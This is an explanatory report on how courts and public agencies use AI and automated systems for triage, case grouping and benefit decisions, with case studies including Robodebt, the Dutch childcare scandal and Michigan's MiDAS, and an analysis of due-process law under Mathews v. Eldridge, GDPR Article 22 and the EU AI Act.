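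Explanations help only if people can use them to check the advice. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* reviews earlier experiments which found that free-form explanations can make people more likely to accept a wrong recommendation, while pointing them to the relevant evidence can make this less likely. The Default Assistant quotes the case file for this reason. Its users caught most of its mistakes but accepted some that unaided students avoided. The trial had no version without quotations, so it cannot show how much the quotations helped.

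*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports that explanations about fairness made people's decisions fairer in an experiment on parole decisions. The experiment measured automation bias by how often participants agreed with the AI. That measure can mislead, because agreeing with good advice is sensible.

Giving people more time does not fully solve the problem of relying on wrong advice. The students in Los Angeles had up to ten minutes per case, more than twice as long as the court's staff spend, and still relied on some wrong advice. A compulsory delay before an official can accept a recommendation would help only if the official used the time to look at the file.

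Deciding before seeing the AI's view might protect independent judgment, but the West Point experiment cannot show whether it does, because its participants gave their own answer first and some still switched to a wrong one. Deciding first also uses up most of the time the AI was supposed to save, since the official has to do the full review. An office could require it for only a random tenth of cases, which would take little extra time, give staff practice and show how often staff and the software disagree.

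Some officials have the opposite problem and ignore useful advice. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on criminal courts, concludes that AI decision aids have had at most modest effects on sentencing and pretrial decisions. Automation bias can also coexist with better decisions overall. In Los Angeles, the assistant prevented more mistakes than it caused. But software that misreads a common type of document can repeat the same error in thousands of cases, whereas tired clerks make mistakes in different places.

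### Effects outside the trials

A trial normally keeps the cases fixed, but in practice the people who file them can react to the tool. If a debt buyer learns which phrases lead the Default Assistant to accept a document, it can put them in every document it files. The assistant would then become less accurate without any change to the software. Faster decisions may also attract more cases. In the earlier example of an office where delay deters some filings, about 15 extra cases a month would take up most of an 18 per cent rise in capacity.

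Appeals take longer to appear than most controlled trials last. The Pakistani figures cover appeals within the district courts up to the end of 2024, about nine months after the first judges received the chatbot. Rulings by the higher courts may take years. If judges decide more cases and the appeal rate stays flat, the total number of appeals also rises, and the work of hearing them offsets some of the time saved.

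The way a trial introduces AI can also change its result. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models judges who respond more to recommendations when they see them in a larger share of their cases. If real judges behave this way, a trial that shows recommendations in half of the cases could underestimate how often judges will follow them when every case includes one.

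Officials might lose skills if they stop doing the work themselves. A recent trial with about 100 law students found no sign of this in the short run. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports that using AI at the start did not reduce students' later understanding of the legal principles, and that AI use improved overall performance by nearly 60 per cent. The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better* reports that students who used AI early did better later even without it, and also discusses the risks of using AI to revise legal analysis. The trial cannot show whether someone who has relied on AI drafts for ten years would still notice a bad one.

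Few institutions can run a trial of every new model, so many look at benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing AI systems. In *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) examined about 1,300 papers on benchmarks for AI agents. They found none that met all of their criteria, which were to use realistic public-sector tasks, link the tasks into a whole process, and report both cost and fairness between groups of people. Only 1.9 per cent of the papers reported fairness and 20.7 per cent reported cost.

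A language model did most of the sorting, and its labels for which benchmarks covered a whole process differed fairly often from those of the human reviewers. It also classed fewer papers as relevant to the public sector than the reviewers did, so it may have missed some. Still, only one paper reported both cost and fairness for any kind of task. Marta's regulator might learn from a high score on one of the other benchmarks that a model can draft a good letter, but not what each letter would cost or whether the model makes more mistakes with complaints in poor English.

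## AI triage in use at courts and agencies

Many courts and agencies have started using AI without waiting for better benchmarks. Most of their tools support decisions through tasks such as sorting new cases, finding facts in long files or filling in routine documents. Sorting matters most when an office is overloaded, because it determines who waits. Sorting mistakes are also easy to miss, because staff rarely look closely at cases ranked near the bottom.

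### How a triage system sorts complaints

A triage system for Marta's regulator would begin by turning letters, emails and attachments into text that software can read. The software then extracts facts such as the company's name, the sum involved and any approaching deadline, and uses them to score how urgent the complaint probably is. Complaints that score above a chosen threshold go straight to a caseworker, and the rest join the ordinary queue. Staff also read a random sample of the rest to check for urgent complaints the software missed.

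Suppose an office receives 10,000 complaints a year, of which 200 are urgent, and the software classifies 90 per cent of each kind correctly. It flags 180 of the urgent complaints and wrongly flags 980 of the 9,800 others, so caseworkers have 1,160 to read first. Fewer than one in six of these is urgent, because a tenth of the non-urgent complaints still outnumber all the urgent ones. The remaining 20 urgent complaints wait in the ordinary queue.

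The office can change these numbers by moving the threshold. The high and low thresholds in the table use invented but plausible results.

| Threshold | Urgent complaints flagged | Others flagged | Total to read first | Urgent complaints missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 140 | 196 | 336 | 60 |
| Middle | 180 | 980 | 1,160 | 20 |
| Low | 196 | 2,940 | 3,136 | 4 |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle means reading 824 more complaints to find 40 more urgent ones, or about 21 for each. Lowering it from middle to low means reading another 1,976 to find 16 more, or about 124 for each. At ten minutes a complaint, that last step takes 329 hours. This may be worthwhile if the urgent complaints concern children in danger, but probably not if they concern late refunds.

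An understaffed office can also raise the threshold for flagging a complaint as urgent until its staff have time to handle every flagged complaint. Its figures for urgent cases would then look good, because urgent complaints that fell below the threshold would count as ordinary.

Checking a small sample of unflagged complaints gives only weak evidence of how many urgent cases the software missed, because urgent cases are rare. At the middle threshold, the software leaves 8,840 complaints unflagged, including 20 urgent ones. A random sample of 500 would contain about one of those 20 on average, and nearly a third of such samples would contain none. Even if staff found none in their sample, the software could have missed about 50 among all the unflagged complaints. Staff would find more missed cases by concentrating on complaints just below the threshold, but they would still need some random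 checks to catch urgent cases that the software scored well below it.

### Grouping similar cases in Brazil and Germany

Courts with thousands of nearly identical cases can sort them by type instead of urgency. The state court of Ceará in Brazil received 692,630 new cases in 2025 and ended the year with more than a million pending. Its MIDAS software groups judges' rulings that have similar wording. If ten rulings order a summons in debt cases, a clerk can analyse them once and prepare all ten letters together. Judges have already made the rulings and the clerk controls the letters, so a bad grouping should waste time but not change who wins.

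*AI and Judicial Productivity* (Pierri, Fontenele and Nunes, 2026) compared 37 clerks who had the MIDAS software with 25 who did not, over about six weeks. Clerks with MIDAS produced about ten more documents a day (37 per cent), and their average time per document was 12 minutes instead of 16. The researchers consider this a minimum effect because 22 of the 37 clerks also did some work without the software. However, the rulings were randomly divided, not the clerks, so the MIDAS group may already have been faster.

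Clerks worked faster with MIDAS, but documents took longer to come out. For rulings of normal priority, the median time until a clerk produced the document was six days with MIDAS and two days without it. One likely reason is that rulings had to wait until enough similar ones had accumulated. Because of this wait, the court gave most of the urgent rulings to the clerks without MIDAS.

The study did not measure the quality of the documents or the effect on the backlog. Faster clerks may just move the bottleneck to judges by sending cases back to them sooner. The study comes from the Inter-American Development Bank, which helps to finance the court's modernisation, and one author is a clerk at the court. The court now plans a statewide randomised trial, which will also test a tool that helps judges draft decisions.

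The Higher Regional Court in Stuttgart had more than 13,000 open appeals in 2023 over diesel cars with allegedly manipulated emissions. Lawyers on both sides used templates, but an appeal could exceed 180 pages and the important facts were not always in the same place. The court and IBM developed an assistant called OLGA, which Spoenle describes in *Artificial intelligence in proceedings relating to the so-called ‘Dieselgate’ scandal*. OLGA finds facts such as the engine type and whether the manufacturer recalled the car, then assigns the appeal to a category that the judges have defined.

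Judges can see where in the file OLGA found each fact, and they make every decision. In quite a few cases the software finds contradictory facts and leaves the classification to a judge. It can also identify drivers who probably have no loss left to claim. If someone paid €40,000 for a car, got €25,000 worth of use out of it and could still sell it for €18,000, the use and resale value together exceed the price. OLGA can then fill in a standard decision for the judges, who may be able to reject the appeal without a hearing.

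Fewer than 5,000 of more than 28,000 appeals were left in autumn 2025. Spoenle does not compare the court with one that lacked the software. Meanwhile, in June 2023, Germany's Federal Court of Justice settled when drivers were entitled to compensation and how much they could get. Judges can decide similar appeals much faster once the law is clear, with or without AI, so OLGA's contribution to the reduction is unknown.

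That ruling also made the first version of OLGA incomplete, because judges now needed each car's mileage and resale value. The project team had to add new features, and the court had to ask the parties for missing data. The original system had taken about six months to develop, so a court could have a tool ready in time for a wave of cases that lasts several years, but a short wave might end before the tool was ready.

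### Picking out easy approvals

The US Social Security Administration uses a model called Quick Disability Determinations to identify disability applications that staff are very likely to approve and for which medical evidence is readily available (Social Security Administration, 2024). The model bases its scores on data from millions of earlier applications. Staff can then process the selected cases first, and applications the model misses still get an ordinary review.

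This makes mistakes less harmful, but it favours people whose cases are easy to prove. Someone with a rare illness and records at six hospitals may need the money just as urgently and still have to wait. The backlog of initial disability claims has fallen by a third from its peak of 1.26 million, according to the Social Security Administration's *Inspector General Report Confirms Significant Customer Service Improvements at Social Security*. The agency's own figure does not separate the model's effect from that of its other changes.

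The Social Security Administration may not know how much its other technology helps either. It hired the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory to analyse its disability programmes, and its auditors recommended that it develop a way to measure whether the results made the programmes faster and more accurate. The agency's inspector general lists that recommendation as still open.

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) lets software approve some benefit claims on its own. Surviving relatives can claim a monthly payment when a veteran's death resulted from military service. Software extracts data from the application and the death certificate and applies fixed rules. If the claim meets every rule, the software can grant the benefit, authorise the payment and produce the letter without human involvement. It cannot refuse a claim, and staff handle any that it cannot grant.

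VA OIG's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) examined 160 of about 8,100 such grants made in the year to August 2024. The evidence supported most of the grants. At least 2 per cent led to improper payments, totalling at least $2.7 million, for example because no medical evidence linked the death to a condition from military service. Nearly all the decisions or letters had some legal or procedural defect. Most decisions listed only the death certificate as evidence, and at least 7,000 notices left out findings in the survivor's favour, which generally bind VA if it reviews the claim later.

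Most of these families received money they were entitled to, so the defects did less damage than you might expect from their number. The defects could still hurt a survivor who later disputes the start date of the payments and cannot tell what evidence VA used. The auditors did not check a similar sample of decisions by staff, so their review cannot show whether the software did worse. Staff decisions had some of the same defects. VA officials said staff often skipped the long explanation the manual required, and in March 2025 VA removed that requirement for everyone.

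VA's quality checks on automated decisions covered mainly whether the software had worked as intended and reached the right result. Staff decisions got a stricter check that included the legal requirements for letters. In July 2026, VA OIG closed its recommendation to revise the quality checklist, but its recommendation to fix the automation itself remains open. Congress had asked VA for a modernisation plan based on the principle that automation should not run from end to end. The plan did not disclose that some of these grants were fully automated.

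VA says a trained employee makes every decision on veterans' own disability claims, according to U.S. Medicine's *AI Helps VA Decrease Claims Backlogs; GAO Warns of Unintended Consequences*. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reports that the average processing time has fallen from 141.5 to 80.7 days since the start of the second Trump administration. Officials credit automation, but no outside evaluation has separated its effect from that of other changes.

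VA also reports 94 per cent accuracy. The War Horse, a military news outlet, puts accuracy at about 94 per cent for each medical issue but 84 per cent for whole claims, so a veteran with several conditions is more likely to face an error than VA's figure suggests. If each issue has a 6 per cent chance of error, a claim with three issues has about a 17 per cent chance of at least one error. Jason Anderson, a former claims rater, told the outlet that the software let him process more claims but that he often had to correct it or find what it had missed.

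### Summaries of asylum interviews

Britain's Home Office uses AI to help officials read asylum files. One tool summarises interview transcripts, which can exceed 50 pages, and the other finds and summarises official information about the applicant's country. Officials still make the decisions. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) found that the first tool saved 23 minutes per case, or 32 per cent of the time officials spent reviewing transcripts, and that the second saved 37 minutes of research.

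These savings come from officials' own records of their time, in offices that the Home Office chose because they were available. Technical specialists also checked every transcript summary before an official saw it and removed the 9 per cent that were inaccurate or incomplete. Keeping this check in daily use would take specialists' time and offset some of the savings, but without it officials would receive the faulty summaries too.

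The summaries did not reference specific parts of the transcript, which made them slow to verify. In the survey after the first phase, about six of the 26 respondents (23 per cent) were not fully confident in them. The Home Office checked a sample of decisions and found similar quality with and without the tools, but the evaluation does not give the sample size.

It also recommended a larger study after deployment. In *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister Norris (2026) confirmed that both tools are now in use and cited the pilots when asked about accuracy. *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026) argues that the tools could be unlawful, partly because they generate new text instead of only retrieving text from the documents. If many applicants challenged their decisions on such grounds, the appeals could take more time than the summaries save.

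AI summaries can influence a case even if nobody uses them to decide it. Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman, which handles complaints about federal agencies, uses them to assign each complaint to the right team and identify the most urgent ones, but never to decide what to do about a complaint. If a summary left out a family's eviction date, the complaint might wait until after the family had lost its home.

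### Judges' own use of AI

More than 60 per cent of American federal judges who answered a survey had used AI in their work, but only 22 per cent used it weekly or daily. Jaitley, Linna and colleagues sent the survey to 502 randomly chosen judges and got 112 replies (*Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, 2026). Judges with no interest in AI may have been less likely to reply. Even if none of the judges who didn't reply had ever used AI, about 14 per cent of the 502 would have.

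Judges most often reported using AI for legal research (30 per cent), followed by reviewing documents (16 per cent). They preferred products designed for lawyers to general chatbots. About a third of the judges allowed or encouraged their staff to use AI, a fifth formally prohibited it, and a quarter had no official policy. Nearly half said their court administration had offered no training, but three quarters of those who were offered it attended.

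With so little regular use, AI probably explains only a small part of how federal courts have kept pace with the surge in self-represented cases. Clerks also use AI for research, and the survey did not measure how much time anyone saved.

State judges may use AI even less consistently. Saxena reports that only 10 to 12 per cent of 135 judges in San Diego County replied to a similar survey, and several who had tried AI stopped using it because it produced inaccurate information. In March 2026 a California appeals court reprimanded a trial judge for signing an order without checking the citations the parties had supplied.

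### What continuous oversight demands of staff

Someone has to keep checking a triage tool after its launch, because the law and the incoming cases change. Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025), in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, interviewed six German officials about how their agencies might oversee AI agents, which can carry out several steps of a task on their own. The officials said that specialists in data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility review a project at specific points, such as when it starts using a new type of data or enters a new stage of deployment, but generally do not keep monitoring it after they approve it.

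This works reasonably well for software that rarely changes. But an agent may take thousands of actions a day, and a separate compliance office could not discuss each unusual one with the staff who use the agent. The researchers therefore want those staff to do more of the monitoring, with some central supervision. However, the officials said their colleagues outside digital units often had few digital skills and a heavy workload, and regarded overseeing imperfect tools as an extra burden.

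The study covered only six people, all recruited through a course that one of the researchers coordinated, so they cannot represent the whole German civil service. Still, VA's experience with survivors' benefits supports their account. In April 2020 an analyst reported that the automated decisions listed only the death certificate as evidence. VA closed the report the same month without changing anything, and auditors found the same problem in decisions made more than three years later.

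Sampling need not take much time. In the example with 10,000 complaints, reading 500 unflagged ones would take about 83 hours a year, around a twentieth of one caseworker's time. It is harder to give someone the authority to stop or change the tool when the sample turns up a serious mistake. Somewhat encouragingly, officials in the interviews reported more success when legal, technical and operational staff worked on a project together from the beginning.

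### Whether speed attracts more cases

None of these evaluations measured whether faster processing led more people to file, and other changes can affect caseloads much more. In 2010, for example, VA made it easier to claim for diseases linked to the herbicide Agent Orange and had to decide 260,000 new and previously refused claims (Thomas, 2026, *VA Disability Benefits*). Diesel claims in Germany also rose after the courts changed the rules on compensation.

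Any effect on the number of new lawsuits probably depends on who files them. A debt collector with thousands of claims would soon notice that one court had become faster and could send more cases there. A widow claiming a survivor's benefit files once, and would probably do so even if the decision took months longer. Ceará's statewide trial could help answer the question if some courts get the tools before others and researchers count new lawsuits as well as finished documents.

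### Writing to the sorting rule

As with the Default Assistant, people who file cases may learn what a triage tool flags. Suppose the office with 10,000 complaints relies on phrases such as "I will lose my home", and a tenth of the people with non-urgent complaints use a chatbot that adds them. If all of those complaints now pass the threshold, the software flags 882 more, and caseworkers have 2,042 to read first instead of 1,160, of which still only 180 are urgent. If the office then raises the threshold, it may miss people in real trouble who described it in their own words.

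There is little direct evidence so far that large filers adapt to the rules used to sort cases. In Brazil, companies now answer automated consumer claims with automated defences, according to Chambers' *The AI Arms Race in the Courts*, which draws on interviews with law firms and companies' legal departments. In 2024 the council that oversees Brazil's courts advised them on how to detect abusive mass litigation. Large filers therefore have the technology to adapt, though this does not show that they have.

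Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial companies, has looked at complaints that people wrote with AI. Some were more coherent and better structured, which should make them easier to sort. Others took caseworkers a disproportionate amount of time to verify. A triage tool that treats a well-organised complaint as a strong one could put these slow-to-verify complaints near the front of the queue.

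A triage score is harder to manipulate when it is based on facts that the office can check elsewhere. The Stuttgart court can get a car's resale value from a commercial database, so a lawyer cannot change it by rewriting the appeal. Regular updates also help, because a phrase that everybody copies will stop predicting approval, as long as staff keep judging cases on their evidence. The Social Security Administration keeps refining its disability model to reflect recent applications.

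An office could also keep its rule for scoring complaints secret. This would make the rule harder for bulk filers to exploit, but someone whose complaint was still waiting could not find out why or point out that the software had misread it.

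## Automated enforcement and the legal requirements of due process

A mistake by a triage system usually makes somebody wait, but when software decides that a person owes money and then collects it, a mistake can cost that person part of their wages. Between 2013 and 2015, Australia, the Netherlands and the US state of Michigan each automated part of the search for overpaid benefits. They wanted to pursue more cases than their staff could investigate, and together they wronged hundreds of thousands of people.

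The three cases are evidence of what can happen when an agency raises its output by cutting out investigation, notice and appeals. They provide little evidence of how often a modern language model would misread a payslip, because none of the systems used one. Australia's did simple arithmetic, Michigan's followed logic trees, and the Dutch one calculated risk scores from patterns in earlier cases.

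### Robodebt in Australia

Many Australian benefits depend on how much a person earns each fortnight. The tax office often had only the total an employer had paid over a whole year. Under the scheme nicknamed Robodebt, which ran from July 2015 to November 2019, software divided that total evenly over the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had declared. If the average was higher and the person did not explain the difference, the system recorded a debt.

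For example, a student might earn A$13,000 in six months of full-time work and claim benefits for the other six months, when she earns nothing. Averaging her income over the year gives A$500 a fortnight. If her benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar she earns above A$100 a fortnight, she appears to have been overpaid by A$200 in each of the 13 fortnights she claimed. She gets a bill for A$2,600, although she owes nothing.

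The Department of Human Services had used the same tax data before, but mainly to choose files for its staff to investigate. *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017) reports that data matching found about 300,000 discrepancies a year, of which staff investigated roughly 20,000. For 2016–17 the department planned about 783,000 reviews. If a full investigation takes five hours and a caseworker has 1,500 hours a year, investigating 20,000 discrepancies required about 67 caseworkers, and fully investigating all the planned reviews would have required 2,610.

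The department could plan so many reviews because it stopped doing most of the work itself. Officers had previously contacted the person and, if necessary, required the employer to provide exact pay details. Under Robodebt, people had to find the evidence themselves, sometimes for work they had done five years earlier. According to the Royal Commission's report on the scheme, which *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) quotes at length, the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Officials also left the compliance team's phone number out of the letters so that people would respond online.

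According to extracts in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, a whistleblower reported that staff were not allowed to check the automated results against evidence they already had. Robodebt therefore let the department process more cases but not lawfully assess more of them, because the law still required officials to work out entitlement from actual fortnightly income. Some of the work also moved to other institutions, such as the Commonwealth Ombudsman, which received 835 approaches about the benefits service in July 2016 and 1,563 in January 2017.

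Nobody seems to have established an overall error rate. The widely quoted figure of 20 per cent was the share of cases in which the department found no debt after hearing from the person. Glenn, then acting Ombudsman, points out that the share had been similar under the manual process. But the 20 per cent figure doesn't cover people who never replied. By late January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system, had debts based on averaging.

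Some of those debts were probably correct, because averaging is accurate for a person with a steady wage. In other cases, averaging understated what a person owed. The Royal Commission concluded from an early pilot that about 60 per cent of the planned reviews would lead to debts that were probably inaccurate.

### Five years of warnings

Government lawyers had warned in late 2014 that averaging might conflict with the law, but the proposal that went to cabinet did not mention it. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* recounts that once the scheme was running, a tribunal rejected debts based on averaging in many individual cases, but the department carried on.

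The Ombudsman's 2017 investigation could have ended the scheme, but Glenn was satisfied that the debts were accurate "based on the information which is available to DHS" (the Department of Human Services). Officials had misled his office. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) names one official who intentionally misled the Ombudsman and another who intentionally misled a second department while the cabinet proposal was being prepared. It clears four other people and finds too little admissible evidence to prosecute anyone.

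The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, after its Solicitor-General advised that parts of the process did not comply with the law. Murphy (2021), the judge who approved the first class-action settlement, found in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Murphy thought incompetence was a more likely explanation than conspiracy on the evidence then before the court. The Royal Commission later also found dishonesty.

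Compensation took even longer. The first settlement provided A$112 million on top of refunds. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved another A$475 million for about 125,000 registered claimants, or A$3,800 each on average, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). Robodebt has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, although the budget package that introduced it was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

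The plan was also doubtful as a way to recover money. The department's staff had already checked about 20,000 of the most suspicious files in each year, and the Royal Commission thought those had probably yielded most of the money. Checking hundreds of thousands of weaker cases was always likely to bring in less per case and accuse more people who owed nothing.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

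From 2013 the Dutch tax administration used a model that scored applications for childcare benefit by how likely they seemed to contain errors or fraud. One of its indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Staff reviewed the highest-scoring applications by hand, but Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that they were not told why an application had scored highly, which left them little to check the score against.

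Much of the harm came from a legal rule that let the tax administration reclaim a family's entire childcare benefit if the parents could not prove that they had paid their full share of the costs. A family that had received €10,000 but could prove paying only €900 of its own €1,000 share could be required to repay the whole €10,000. The country's highest administrative court accepted this approach until October 2019. The administration also stopped payments to entire groups of parents because it suspected the childcare agency they used, and it refused ordinary repayment plans to many parents whom it had labelled as deliberately or grossly at fault.

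In 2017 the Dutch national ombudsman criticised the treatment of more than 200 families. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that officials, lawmakers and judges had all failed the affected parents, and the government resigned a month later. In 2021 the data protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data. By 2025 the government had recognised around 40,000 parents as victims. There is no useful error rate for the model, because many of these parents came under suspicion in other ways.

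Almost 70,000 parents then applied for compensation. Staff had to reconstruct old files one at a time, which created a new backlog, and some parents again waited years.

### MiDAS in Michigan

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency was deep in debt after the 2008 financial crisis, and the state's auditors suspected that it had overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments. The agency had contractors build an automated system called MiDAS (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). The system cost $52 million, according to Bridge Michigan.

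MiDAS looked for discrepancies in the records of people who had received unemployment benefits. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, it then sent them a questionnaire, used logic trees to decide whether they had committed fraud, and started to collect the money. This could include taking tax refunds and part of a person's wages. The state later admitted that nobody had checked the computer's conclusions.

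The system flagged more than 50,000 potential fraud cases between October 2013 and August 2015, according to Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017). It wrongly accused about 40,000 people. The state reviewed about 22,000 of the findings and determined that 93 per cent did not involve fraud. Some of the people in those cases may still have been overpaid through an honest mistake, so the figure does not measure how often the system wrongly claimed an overpayment.

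The agency completed a wider review in August 2017 and found errors in 85 per cent of the fraud findings the computer had made alone and in 44 per cent of those in which staff had played some part. Staff may have handled different kinds of case, so the comparison does not prove that their involvement halved the error rate. An error rate of 44 per cent is still terrible, and suggests that adding a person to a bad process does not fix it.

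Proper checking would have been affordable. Checking 50,000 cases at two hours each would have taken 100,000 hours, the work of about 36 full-time caseworkers over the system's 22 months. If each caseworker cost $100,000 a year, the total would have been under $7 million.

Most people did not learn of the finding until it was too late to appeal, and the agency did not answer calls, according to Justia's *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), a summary of a federal appeals ruling. The court allowed a due process claim against agency officials to proceed because the right to a hearing before losing this money was already clear. The four remaining plaintiffs ultimately failed to prove their case, according to Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023).

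In a separate lawsuit in the state's courts, Michigan's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that victims could receive damages, and the state then agreed to pay $20 million, Michigan Public (2022) reported. A judge gave the settlement final approval in January 2024, almost nine years after the lawsuit began. The money went to about 3,000 people, a small fraction of those accused, although the state had already refunded others.

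### Bad software and bad procedure

| Source of failure | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits | MiDAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Spread pay over fortnights in which people had not worked | Used nationality to score risk | Treated discrepancies as fraud |
| Burden of proof | People had to disprove a debt with old payslips | Parents had to prove every payment or lose the whole benefit | A questionnaire replaced an investigation |
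| Notice | Some letters went to old addresses, and debt notices did not explain the sum | Many parents could not find out what they had done wrong | Most people heard of the finding too late |
| Appeals | Tribunal rulings did not stop the scheme | Objections could take years, and judges upheld the harsh rule until 2019 | Collection began without a hearing |

The software performed worst in Michigan, where nearly all the fraud findings checked in the first review were wrong. In the Netherlands, the model's main fault was that it exposed some families to suspicion more than others, but the repayment rule would still have ruined many families if the model had chosen them at random.

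Robodebt lies in between. Income averaging gave wrong results for anyone with irregular work, but the student in the example could have cleared up the mistake in one conversation with an officer willing to ring her employer. The department had removed officers from that role, so it turned an unreliable estimate into a debt.

These failures also made one another harder to notice. People who don't get the letter don't object, and an agency may take their silence as a sign that the software works. In Australia, silence counted against people, because the system applied averaging when they didn't reply.

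### What American law requires

American courts decide how much procedure the government owes a person with a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). George Eldridge had lost his disability benefits after a review on paper and argued that he should have had a hearing first. The Supreme Court weighed three factors:

- how much the person stands to lose
- how likely the existing procedure is to produce a wrong decision, and how much an additional safeguard would reduce that risk
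- what the safeguard would cost the government in money and staff time, along with its other interests.

Eldridge lost. The court reasoned that doctors' reports settled most such cases, that he had been able to see the evidence and answer it in writing, and that he could recover the payments he had missed if he won a later hearing. But since *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), people on basic welfare have had a right to a hearing before their payments stop, because they may have nothing else to live on.

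The error rate was also in dispute in *Mathews*. Officials had reversed 58.6 per cent of the decisions that people took to a late stage of appeal, but only 3.3 per cent of all decisions. An agency that automates its decisions can likewise choose the figure that makes its errors look rarer.

Judges do not do the sum, but it can be written roughly as follows. A safeguard is worth having if

d × L > C,

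where d is the reduction in the chance of a wrong decision, L is the loss that a wrong decision causes, and C is the cost of the safeguard per case. MiDAS fails this test easily. Suppose a two-hour check at $60 an hour would have cut the rate of false accusations from 93 to 43 per cent. Then d is 0.5, and the check was worth its $120 if a false accusation did more than $240 of damage. Some victims lost their homes.

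### What European law requires

Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right doesn't apply if a contract makes the automation necessary, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law permits it and contains suitable safeguards. In the contract and consent cases, the person can give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to step in.

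An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign off whatever the software suggests. The CJEU made this harder in its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated a woman's credit score, and a lender then refused her a loan. The agency argued that it had only produced a number and the lender had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

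The ruling would help Marta if her bank had relied on a credit agency's score. It also affects how many staff an institution needs, because an official who approves hundreds of scores a day may not count as a human decision-maker. The court did not say exactly how much influence a score may have, so an agency cannot work out how many minutes of review per file would be enough.

The EU's AI Act classes AI as high-risk if public authorities use it to decide who gets, keeps or must repay essential benefits. The same applies to AI that helps judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case. The Act allows both uses, but authorities will have to assign trained people with the power to overrule the system, and providers will have to design it so that those people can understand and stop it. Tools for purely administrative work, such as removing names from judgments, are not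 classed as high-risk.

These rules apply from 2 December 2027, as do the rules for other standalone high-risk systems. The Act as passed in 2024 gave public authorities until August 2030 to make older high-risk systems comply, so some of those systems could run for years before they have to meet the requirements.

The Dutch model would very probably have counted as high-risk under the AI Act. Robodebt might have fallen outside the Act, because its definition of AI is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules written by people. Article 22 of the GDPR does not have this gap because it applies to any kind of automated processing. A government that prepares only for the AI Act could therefore overlook rule-based systems, the type that did the most damage in Australia.

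### Ranking a complaint and issuing a fine

Under the *Mathews* factors, the amount of process an agency owes can vary between uses of the same software. Suppose a regulator uses a model to decide which complaints its staff read first. A wrong score usually delays a person's complaint by some weeks. Letting everyone argue about their place in the queue would take far more time than it saved. An American court might not reach the three factors, because the constitutional right to due process protects life, liberty and property, and a complainant rarely has a property right to a regulator's attention.

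But if staff never get to the bottom of the queue, a low score becomes a rejection that nobody has approved. An office with a growing backlog can start rejecting complaints this way without deciding to, so it should set a deadline for a person to read every complaint, whatever its score. If it can't meet that deadline, it is rejecting complaints and owes the people who filed them at least a notice.

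Now suppose the regulator lets software fine small companies €500 for breaking a reporting rule. If 5 per cent of the fines are wrong and a 15-minute check catches four fifths of those, the check prevents a wrong fine in 4 per cent of cases. It is worth 0.04 × €500 = €20 per case and costs about €10 in staff time, so the regulator should do it.

If only 0.5 per cent of the fines are wrong, the check is worth €2, which is less than it costs. At the same error rate, it would be worth €20 again for a fine of €5,000. A flat sum also understates the loss to a sole trader who needs that €500 for rent. Whatever the error rate, the company must have a chance to reply before the regulator takes the money. In Europe a fully automated fine would have legal effects, so the regulator would need a law that allows it and sets out safeguards.

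### The case for automating anyway

People also suffer when an agency requires careful human work that takes years. Even in *Mathews*, the wait between losing the benefit and a decision after a full hearing was over a year, and people had only the promise of back pay in the meantime. American veterans with disputed claims waited far longer.

American judges have recognised that delay can itself be unfair. When Wayne County, Michigan, seized people's cars and gave them no timely way to contest the seizure, the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, required a hearing within two weeks. In 2024, the Supreme Court ruled in another case, *Culley v. Marshall*, that owners have no right to a separate early hearing, but it confirmed that the main hearing must be timely.

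Human decisions can also be inconsistent. *Refugee Roulette*, a 2007 study of American asylum cases by Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, found that one judge in Miami granted asylum to 5 per cent of Colombian applicants, while another in the same building granted it to 88 per cent. Differences between the cases could hardly explain such a gap. Software that gives identical files identical answers would remove this source of inconsistency.

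A uniform error is also easier to undo. Every Robodebt calculation used the same rule, so the court could declare a whole class of debts invalid at once, and the government could identify the people to repay. No similar correction is possible for the people who happened to get the harsher judge in Miami.

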